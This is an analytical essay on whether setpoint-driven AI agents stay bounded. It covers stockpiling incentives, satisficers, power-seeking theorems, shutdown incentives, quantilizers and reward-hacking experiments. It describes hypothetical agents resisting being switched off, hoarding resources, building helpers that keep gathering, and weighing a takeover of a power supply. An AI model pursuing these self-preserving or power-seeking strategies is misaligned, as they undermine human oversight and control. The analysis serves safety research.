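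The setpoint doesn't appear in this calculation. Agents with setpoints of 50 and 200 would both store two units, as long as they used a unit a day and lost the same amount on a day without one. The limit comes from the drawbacks of storage. The agent stores units because it is pursuing the right goal, unlike the maze agents that collected surplus keys, which had learned the wrong one.

The bounded drive limits how much the agent will give up for protection. Without a store, the agent loses 0.1 points a day on average, so even perfect protection is worth no more than that. But if each unit of protection takes only a small fraction of a point, the agent might still acquire a great deal of it within that limit.

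How much more the agent stores as the penalty per unit falls depends on the kind of failure it faces. When failures are independent, each tenfold drop in the penalty adds only one unit to the store, and at a millionth of a point per unit the agent stores five. With long outages, the chance of going short falls more slowly as the store grows. If that chance is 0.1/(n + 1) with a store of n units, the agent stores 9 units instead of 2 at a penalty of 0.001 points per unit, and 99 instead of 4 at 0.00001.

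A more capable agent can probably acquire and store things with less effort, so the same reward function could lead it to hold a much larger stock. Harm to other people doesn't limit how much it acquires unless the designer has included that harm in its reward.

The agent can also end up storing nothing. With a drive-reduction reward and a plain-distance drive, a one-unit shortfall that the agent makes up the next day lowers its return by only 1 − γ, which is 0.001 at γ = 0.999. Storing even the first unit would then reduce the return by much more than the shortfall it prevents. The figure of 1 point applies to a shortfall that the agent never makes up.

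### Would a satisficer do better?

One response is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected result passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. If the agent in the storage example accepted any plan with at most a 0.01 chance of going short, it could store one unit and stop, but it could also store a thousand, since that plan passes too.

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily pass its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the planning to the maximiser. In his example, a satisficer accepts any plan that produces at least nine paperclips on average, so being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough. An agent that always picks the best option does at least as well on average as one that sometimes settles for less, so becoming a maximiser would also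 meet the threshold.

Several commenters replied that a satisficer whose plan already passes the threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong agrees that such an agent could be content to stay as it is, but points out that becoming a maximiser would satisfy it equally well. The choice then depends on how the agent breaks ties, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. Satisficing therefore permits the change, but the title's "want" is too strong for the general case.

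A commenter called BruceyB found a case where the satisficer does need to change. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she would expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse it and expect nine, so she has to rewrite herself as a maximiser to meet her threshold.

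Sally wouldn't need to do this if she could choose her whole strategy before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. Another commenter replied that it would do so only when necessary, because it still breaks ties in its usual way when several strategies pass the threshold. That seems right, so the satisficer's behaviour again depends on its tie-breaking rule.

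For homeostatic agents, it matters whether the limit applies to each outcome or to the average across outcomes. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The average is ten, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine accepts, although it will almost certainly get nothing. If the agent instead counts any number of paperclips above nine as nine before taking the average, the gamble is practically worthless to it. Armstrong regards this second agent as a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

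An agent that maximises drive reduction is a bounded maximiser, because it applies the drive formula to each outcome before averaging. It can't turn into a maximiser because it already is one. It also avoids overshooting, unlike an agent with a simple cap at nine. But it still keeps trying to make a good result more certain, as Armstrong says bounded maximisers do. His example is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made. The store of units grows for the same reason.

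An agent might also delegate the gathering of resources. One commenter warned that an easy way to satisfy a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as much as possible, and that the helper may carry on after its maker is satisfied. Our robot, for example, could build a machine that fills batteries all day. Once the robot's own charge is 100, its drive stays at zero however many batteries the machine fills. The penalty for excess covers only charge inside the robot, so the robot has no reason to switch the machine off.

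### Counting goals that favour having more options

Some researchers have tried to show that agents tend to seek power or resources whatever their goals are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result of this kind for satisficers as well as maximisers.

Their example is a game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Give these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, and compare a maximiser with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3:

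| Utility of cherry, apple and death | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of choosing death |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Survives | 0 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | 0 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Survives | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Dies | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Dies | 0.5 |

The maximiser survives in four cases out of six. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours death. (The paper's caption gives two-thirds as the share that strictly favours survival under every rule, but its figures for satisficing give one-third.) Averaged over all six cases, the satisficer chooses death as often as the maximiser does, a third of the time.

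The general theorem concerns *retargetable* decision rules, whose choices change when someone reassigns the values of the outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses between a smaller set of outcomes, A, and a larger set, B. If every assignment of values that leads it to choose A is matched by n others that lead it to choose B, with no overlap between the groups, then a counting argument shows that among all the rearrangements of any given assignment, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The theorem applies to the Pac-Man satisficer because {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {death}.

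This is a fact about a collection of possible agents, and it doesn't predict what any particular one will do. Suppose our robot can choose between a room where it can hold any charge from 90 to 110 and another where it can hold any charge from 0 to 150. Of the 151 whole-number setpoints from 0 to 150, 130 give a robot a reason to choose the second room, but our robot has no such reason because its setpoint is 100, which it can hold in either room.

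The theorem may not apply to homeostatic agents without further work, because it requires the functions produced by rearranging values to be among those under consideration. A drive has a single low point and rises on both sides. Shuffling its values among the possible charges usually produces a jagged function without that shape. To apply the theorem to homeostatic agents only, we would have to find enough rearrangements that still have a drive's shape.

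Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. But the results do suggest why weak agents can look harmless. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make it collect treasure elsewhere. Likewise, a robot that never stockpiles batteries may be unable to find any, in which case its restraint would not last as its abilities improved.

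### Does nearly every goal favour more resources?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain things, such as survival and resources, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this idea using expected-utility theory. He describes each position an agent could be in by its set of available *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. An agent has more power when this set is larger.

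Tarsney then considers an agent with randomly generated goals. If one position offers every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of options extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position, because whatever its goals are, it can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

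That last step fails for an agent that is certain to get its best outcome, since nothing can make that outcome more likely. A robot that was sure to hold its setpoint forever would gain nothing from more power. But a real robot always faces some risk of a shortage, and any such risk, however small, means it could gain from more power.

Positions cannot always be compared by power in this sense. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants the ability to bring about the few good ones. A homeostatic agent that already holds its setpoint mostly has reason to want protection, so it would favour stores and backups over new abilities.

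The prediction is strongest for agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Even then, Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or that would have to give up a lot to seek power. A bounded drive fits this exception, as we can see if the robot gets a chance to take over the building's power supply. Success would end all future shortages, and failure would leave its battery empty for good, a loss of 100 points. If the robot expects to lose only 1 point to shortages by not trying, it should try only if the chance of failure is below 1%.

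By contrast, a robot that earns a point per unit and expects 1,000 points in total should accept any chance of failure below 50% if success would double that total and failure would reduce it to nothing. But a homeostatic robot with an unreliable supply, which expects to lose 50 points to shortages, should accept the same odds. A homeostatic robot's caution therefore depends on a secure supply as well as a bounded drive.

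Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. To show how these claims differ, he notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the law.

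The storage example supports the first claim and, when storage is easy enough, the second. It doesn't support the third by itself, since two spare units in a cupboard don't threaten anyone. To conclude that the agent would build a dangerous stockpile, we would also have to assume that storage is very easy, that long outages are likely and that the agent's reward doesn't depend on harm to others. Each of these assumptions may be true of some future agent, but none follows from its having a setpoint.

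Thorstad also criticises the theorems directly, mainly a 2021 result by Turner and other colleagues that the 2022 paper generalises. In that result, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leads to a single state, while staying on keeps many states available. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should now go to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as roughly one outcome, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. A homeostatic agent, for example, has no use for fifty different ways of being overcharged.

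Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about an agent that has had a particular training. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. We can easily describe a version of him with these two values swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. This is a fair criticism of predicting behaviour by counting goals, but it doesn't show that training reliably produces safe goals. His evidence for that is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good reasons. A model's answer to a question about a goal can differ from its behaviour over a hundred steps, as the runaway runs with a bounded target showed.

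### Are homeostatic agents easier to interrupt?

Pihlakas (2025) argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that agents with setpoints have less at stake because each of their goals has a level that is enough. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. It would also be easier to correct or shut down, since an agent whose targets are met has little reason to prevent people from giving it new ones.

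The first part of this fits the satiation guarantee, but the agent may rest less often than this suggests. Pihlakas wants agents to have many needs so that no single one dominates. If an agent has ten independent needs and each is met 90% of the time, all ten are met only about 35% of the time.

In an addendum, Pihlakas concedes that instrumental goals such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks can remain unbounded, and suggests that diminishing returns would make them safer. In the storage example, returns diminish very fast, but if storage is free, the agent still has no reason to stop. Diminishing returns only restrain an agent that has something else to spend its effort on. The many competing needs Pihlakas describes could provide this, because storing more would take time away from unmet needs. Once all its needs were met, the agent would have spare time and nothing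 else to spend it on, so it would lose that restraint.

The claim about interruption rests partly on extra features, such as the agent's expectation that its setpoints will change and its separate goal of being agreeable. To see what the drive contributes by itself, we can work out what the robot loses when someone switches it off.

The answer depends on how the designer scores the time after the agent's needs are met. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this for idealised agents that maximise expected reward. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The agent's total reward doesn't change after death, so death has an implicit score of zero. They prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will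 seek it if its rewards are always negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them, because the score for death stays at zero.

Drive-reduction rewards can be positive or negative, so what the robot loses by being switched off depends on its charge. If it stays on, its total future reward is its current drive minus the weighted average of its future drives. If being switched off scores zero, it loses that total. A robot at its setpoint has a current drive of zero, so it loses nothing, and it may gain slightly by avoiding the small deviations that come with staying on. A robot that is short of charge and expects to recover loses something, though never more than its current drive. A robot stuck 5 units below its setpoint in cold weather loses nothing, because it doesn't expect to improve.

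Small changes in the reward alter this result. The table shows what switching off costs a robot with γ = 0.9 that can gain 10 units a step and has no drain:

| How the designer scores the robot | Switched off at 100 | Switched off at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, then zero | No change | Loses 34.39 |
| Penalty of (1 − γ) times the drive at each step, then zero | No change | Gains 5.61 |
| Drive reduction plus 1 point for each step it is on, then zero | Loses 10 | Loses 44.39 |
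| Drive reduction, treating a switched-off robot as empty | Loses 100 | Loses 94.39 |

As shown earlier, the first two rewards have the same best policy for an agent that runs without interruption. This equivalence fails when an episode can end with the drive above zero. A robot at 60, for example, has a reason to delay the switch-off under the first reward and to bring it about under the second.

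The last row scores a robot that no one recharges as empty rather than as zero. This gives a fully charged robot a large reason to stay on, and it would then have the same reason to protect its power supply and its off switch. A designer could easily choose this scoring for good reasons, since it seems more accurate when the robot will in fact go flat.

Making the robot prefer being off isn't obviously safer. Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with this preference might destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. A robot that gained from being off might drain its battery on purpose or provoke someone into switching it off.

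All of this describes the best policy for each reward, which a trained robot may not have learned. Martin and colleagues prove that one kind of idealised learner grows more and more confident that it won't die on its present course, whatever the true risk, because it only observes its own survival. A robot trained in simulation can learn about being switched off, but only if some training episodes end that way. A researcher could test whether robots learn to resist by training them under each of the four rewards, with a technician who sometimes switches them off and a door they can close to keep the technician out. If they learn the best policy, robots with the first reward should close the door when they are at 60 and expect to recharge, but have no reason to close it at 100.

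## Which designs would make the bound firmer, and what does each assume?

A drive with a lowest point limits what the robot can gain by charging, but not how many spare batteries it might store or machines it might build. It also has no effect if the robot has learned to pursue something else. Researchers have proposed several ways to close these gaps, but have tested few of them in an environment that changed after training.

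### A band instead of a point

The designer could set the drive to zero across the whole band from 90 to 110 instead of only at 100. The robot could then work for 20 minutes between visits to the pads, because corrections inside the band would earn no reward. With a point target, it loses reward with every unit it drains, so it keeps returning to the pads.

That guarantee covers only the present moment. If the power sometimes fails, a robot at 110 can wait out a 20-minute cut without leaving the band, while a robot at 100 can wait out only 10 minutes. The best policy therefore stays near the top, and the band acts like a point target of about 110. Staying there also leaves the robot little tolerance for meter errors. With a reading of 100, the meter can be wrong by 10 units before the true charge leaves the band, but at the top edge an error of one unit is enough. A small penalty inside the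 band that rises with distance from 100 would help if it outweighed the value of the reserve.

A band also does nothing for an agent that ignores it, as GPT-4o mini did in its runaway runs.

### Squaring deviations before adding them

An agent with several objectives needs a way to combine them. A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one objective pay for any loss on another. Suppose the robot also delivers parcels, worth 1 point each, and can deliver 3 more for every unit it lets its charge fall below 100. One designer subtracts 2 points per unit of shortfall, and another subtracts 0.1 times the shortfall squared:

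| Shortfall | Extra parcels | Score with weighted sum | Score with squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | −700 |

The weighted sum favours running the battery flat. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 would make it favour no shortfall at all, so it always favours one extreme or the other. The squared penalty is *convex*, meaning that each further unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty than the last, and it favours a compromise of 15 units.

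The compromise depends on the exchange rate, though. In a busier building where each unit of shortfall allows 30 extra parcels, the robot also runs the battery flat under the squared rule, for a score of 2,000. The designer can prevent this by making the score for parcels concave too. If that score is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of extra parcels, the robot's best shortfall is about 2.1 units in the old building and 2.2 in the new one.

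Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested both kinds of rule in four small grid worlds. One rule squares deviations and leaves the task reward linear, while another takes the logarithm of gains and penalises losses exponentially. In Sokoban, where the agent must move a box without pushing it into a corner, the logarithmic rule averaged 11.06 points during training and the squared rule averaged −15.35. The scores hardly changed when the researchers multiplied the task reward by 100, but all five rules they compared scored about −15 when they divided the penalty signal by 100. The logarithm therefore protects against an inflated task reward but not against a weakened penalty.

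The comparison rule used a fixed threshold and eventually did about as well as the best of the new rules. Smith and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum. They also rescaled the rewards before training, so the results don't show how a frozen policy would respond to a new exchange rate.

Concave rules can also make an agent too cautious. With dozens of objectives, every available action may be bad for at least one of them, and the agent then does nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the concave rule blocks an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

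### Limits on what the agent holds

The drive covers only the charge inside the robot, so the robot had a reason to stockpile in the storage example. The obvious remedy is to count stored charge as well, with either a penalty for each unit or a fixed cap.

A penalty on stored units limits how many are worth holding, however the supply fails. The agent in that example lost 1 point for each day without a unit, so no store could prevent a loss of more than 1 point a day. If the penalty is 0.001 points a day for each stored unit, holding more than 1,000 units is never worthwhile, even in a building where deliveries stop for months. This limit is loose compared with the two units the agent stored when failures were independent, but it still holds in a new environment if the penalty and the loss per day stay the same.

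A cap is firmer but less flexible. An agent capped at five units will run out during any outage longer than five days, even if it had good reasons to store more. Agents can also treat a visible cap as a target, as a small minority of the agents that shared computing capacity did.

Both remedies depend on what counts as a holding. If the rule covers only batteries in the robot's cupboard, the robot can leave them in the corridor or build a machine to hold them. A better definition would include everything the robot can draw on, but someone would have to measure that, which is harder in a building with unfamiliar places to store things. The experiments described here capped requests and consumption, and none tested a cap on holdings.

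### A ceiling on the average

Satisficers can turn into maximisers, according to *Agents that don't become maximisers*, because the score they give a plan never falls as its expected utility rises. Stuart Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer adds an upper limit. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes it as an agent that keeps its expected utility between two bounds, q and r. Becoming a maximiser is usually not an acceptable plan for this agent, because it would push expected utility above r.

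Setting both an upper and a lower bound doesn't always prevent an agent from rewriting itself as a maximiser. Suppose a robot must keep the expected number of batteries in a store between 90 and 110. In a building that has only 100 batteries, collecting all of them satisfies both bounds, so the robot could rewrite itself as a maximiser. If someone then moved it to a building with 10,000 batteries, it would have no upper limit on how many it collected.

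The bounds also apply to the average, not to each outcome, so the robot could toss a coin and collect either 200 batteries or none. If it can predict outcomes with certainty, it could instead maximise a quantity that equals 1 when the number of batteries is within the bounds and 0 otherwise. It would then have the familiar reason to keep making sure of its success.

The post's examples use two options whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses blindly gets 1/2 on average, and one that takes the higher value gets 2/3. An agent whose bounds lie just around 1/2 may prefer not to know the values if it would take the higher option once it knew them. The post also describes a policy of taking the higher option if both exceed 1/2 and otherwise choosing at random, which matches no natural goal. The post gives this policy's average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48,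 because the higher of two numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6. Armstrong presents the design as a demonstration that such agents can exist and doesn't recommend it for practical use.

### Sampling from what people would do

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another alternative to maximising, the *quantilizer*. It starts with a *base distribution* over actions, such as those a trusted person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

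The proof is short. The quantilizer discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If every cost is zero or positive, the expected cost can't grow by more than the same factor. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans a trusted operator might choose involves hoarding the building's batteries, which does 1,000 points of harm. In the worst case, those plans rank highest:

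| Rule | Chance of hoarding | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the operator | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Maximise | Certain | 1,000 |

The main attraction of a quantilizer is that its bound covers harms even if they don't appear in the robot's reward. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will also rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection weakens if the people the quantilizer imitates routinely delegate work to powerful optimisers.

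The bound becomes much weaker when it is applied separately to each decision in a sequence. Suppose hoarding takes five steps and the operator takes each one 10% of the time, so the operator completes all five once in 100,000 attempts. A robot that picks from the top 10% at every step could complete them every time, which makes it 100,000 times as likely as the operator to hoard, rather than 10 times. Choosing among whole plans restores the original bound but leaves a vast number of plans to consider. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, but it assumes that harms are independent, which probably excludes those that build up over several steps.

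In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) studies when the bound is useful by dividing true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. If the implicit part is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average written reward minus k/q. For k = 2 and q = 0.1, k/q is 20. If the written reward can underestimate performance without limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization.

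Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three games with flawed rewards. In Hopper, for example, the designer wanted a simulated leg to travel forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learners in all three games. Only the Hopper quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" therefore overstates the results.

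### Staying close in a new environment

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's average harm, which can rise in a new building. If a trusted operator's usual plans now do 5 points of harm on average instead of 0.1, a robot that picks from the top 10% of those plans could average 50. Using a learned imitation of the operator adds another problem, because the imitation has to extrapolate to situations that never came up in its training data.

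Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse this for a related method, which limits the *KL divergence* between an agent and its base policy. This divergence measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the agent rather than the base policy was choosing the actions. They prove that when the base policy is an idealised imitation of a trusted person, and something simple but unprecedented happens, a policy can get nearly maximal reward while diverging only slightly from the base policy. The imitation still assigns some probability to the person behaving very differently after such an event, and the agent can exploit this. Adding demonstrations reduces the problem only extremely slowly.

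An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, illustrates part of the argument. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. When its divergence from the base policy was limited to 20 units for the whole conversation, it learned to say almost nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. With a limit of 10, it often did the same. A limit of 10 lets an agent always behave in a way that the base policy would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a limit of only 2.3 for each choice, so the experiment doesn't show that a mild quantilizer would fail this way.

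Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the person it imitates. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of those models is true, an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. No one knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. It would also ask for help most often where conditions are new.

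The most relevant experiment for a regulated variable involves blood sugar. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, using a reward that put too much weight on insulin's price. They compared agents that stayed close to a base policy in the *actions* they took with agents that stayed close in the *situations* they reached as well:

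| Training | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward alone | −599.0 |
| Close in actions | −74.8 |
| Close in situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Correct reward | −43.4 |

Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in the agent's actions, but the shortfall adds up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. An agent that has to stay close in the situations it reaches can't let this happen. The figures come from the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

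Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations:

improvement ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here g is the improvement in the flawed reward, r is its correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the agent's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. With g = 1, r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.25, so the agent may do worse than the base policy. A designer who measured r in the old environment can't assume it holds in a new one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that the agent should stay closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker.

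### Planning without a maximum

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have developed planners that don't maximise a reward. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called an *aspiration set*. One of the paper's examples is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. A robot's aspiration set could limit its charge, its spare batteries and its use of other people's sockets at the same time, without combining them into one score.

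The planner works out which expected totals each action could still lead to. Suppose the robot's aspiration is to take in 10 units on average, and one route can produce any total from 0 to 8 while another can produce any from 12 to 20. The robot can choose between the routes with equal probability, aiming for 8 on the first or 12 on the second. It then treats that number as its new aspiration and repeats the process at the next step. If the model of the world is correct and the original aspiration is possible, this guarantees an acceptable expected total.

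Like the doubly bounded satisficer's guarantee, this one applies to averages, and the robot in the example never takes in exactly 10. Dima and colleagues suggest using the remaining freedom to favour actions that keep the total predictable, or that avoid states from which a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against fully optimising such criteria, because an imperfect safety measure can go wrong in the same way as an imperfect reward.

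The algorithm requires a finite world in which no state occurs twice and the agent knows the transition probabilities. Adding a step counter makes every state unique, but it doesn't give the agent the right probabilities in an unfamiliar building. If the model predicts 10 units from a pad that doesn't work, the plan will meet its aspiration in the model but not in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover what helpers collect unless one of the totals includes it. The published tests used small random worlds to check how quickly the planner could set up its calculations, not how well it performed when the world changed.

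### Training past the setpoint

An agent that has never been full may not have learned to stop eating, so the direct remedy is to train it with abundant food. In the earlier pellet example, an agent that always eats five pellets scores 20 points less than the best policy when it starts at 70, and 50 less when it starts at 100. If training doesn't correct habits that lose less than 1 point on average, then to correct this one, more than 5% of episodes must start at 70, or more than 2% must start at 100.

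The designer should also vary the food supply independently of the starting level. If the agent is full only in well-stocked rooms, it could learn to eat little whenever it sees plenty of food, and starve in such a room. Varying the portion size makes counting pellets unreliable, so the agent has to check its level.

Varying the sensors helps only if the agent has another source of information. Suppose the designer adds a random error to the robot's only meter in each episode. However long it trains, the robot can't learn whether a reading of 100 means a true value of 90 or 110. With three independent meters, it could learn to rely on the two that agree.

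The evidence for these measures comes from agents without setpoints, such as those trained on CoinRun. A comparable test on a homeostatic agent would take few resources, and the share of abundant episodes such an agent needs could be quite different.

### Learning from a signal the agent can't alter

No training set covers every building, so the designer could let the robot keep learning from a sealed voltmeter that it can read but not adjust. If the robot develops a habit that moves its charge away from 100, it loses reward, and jamming its own meter earns it nothing. This restores the incentive to hold the true charge but does not guarantee that training will succeed.

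The robot also has to survive long enough to learn from its mistakes. Continued learning might also erode what it had learned about surpluses, since after months in a building with weak pads it would have had no recent practice at stopping. Simulated episodes of abundance could help preserve that learning. The robot would also need regular retesting, because its policy would keep changing after each test.

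Agents have recovered from changed conditions by continuing to learn, but those experiments don't test the protection because the agents had no opportunity to tamper with the signal. A sealed voltmeter also protects only the variable the designer chose. If people want the robot to be able to reach the next pad, but each unit of charge takes it half as far in the cold, holding a charge of exactly 100 may leave it stranded.
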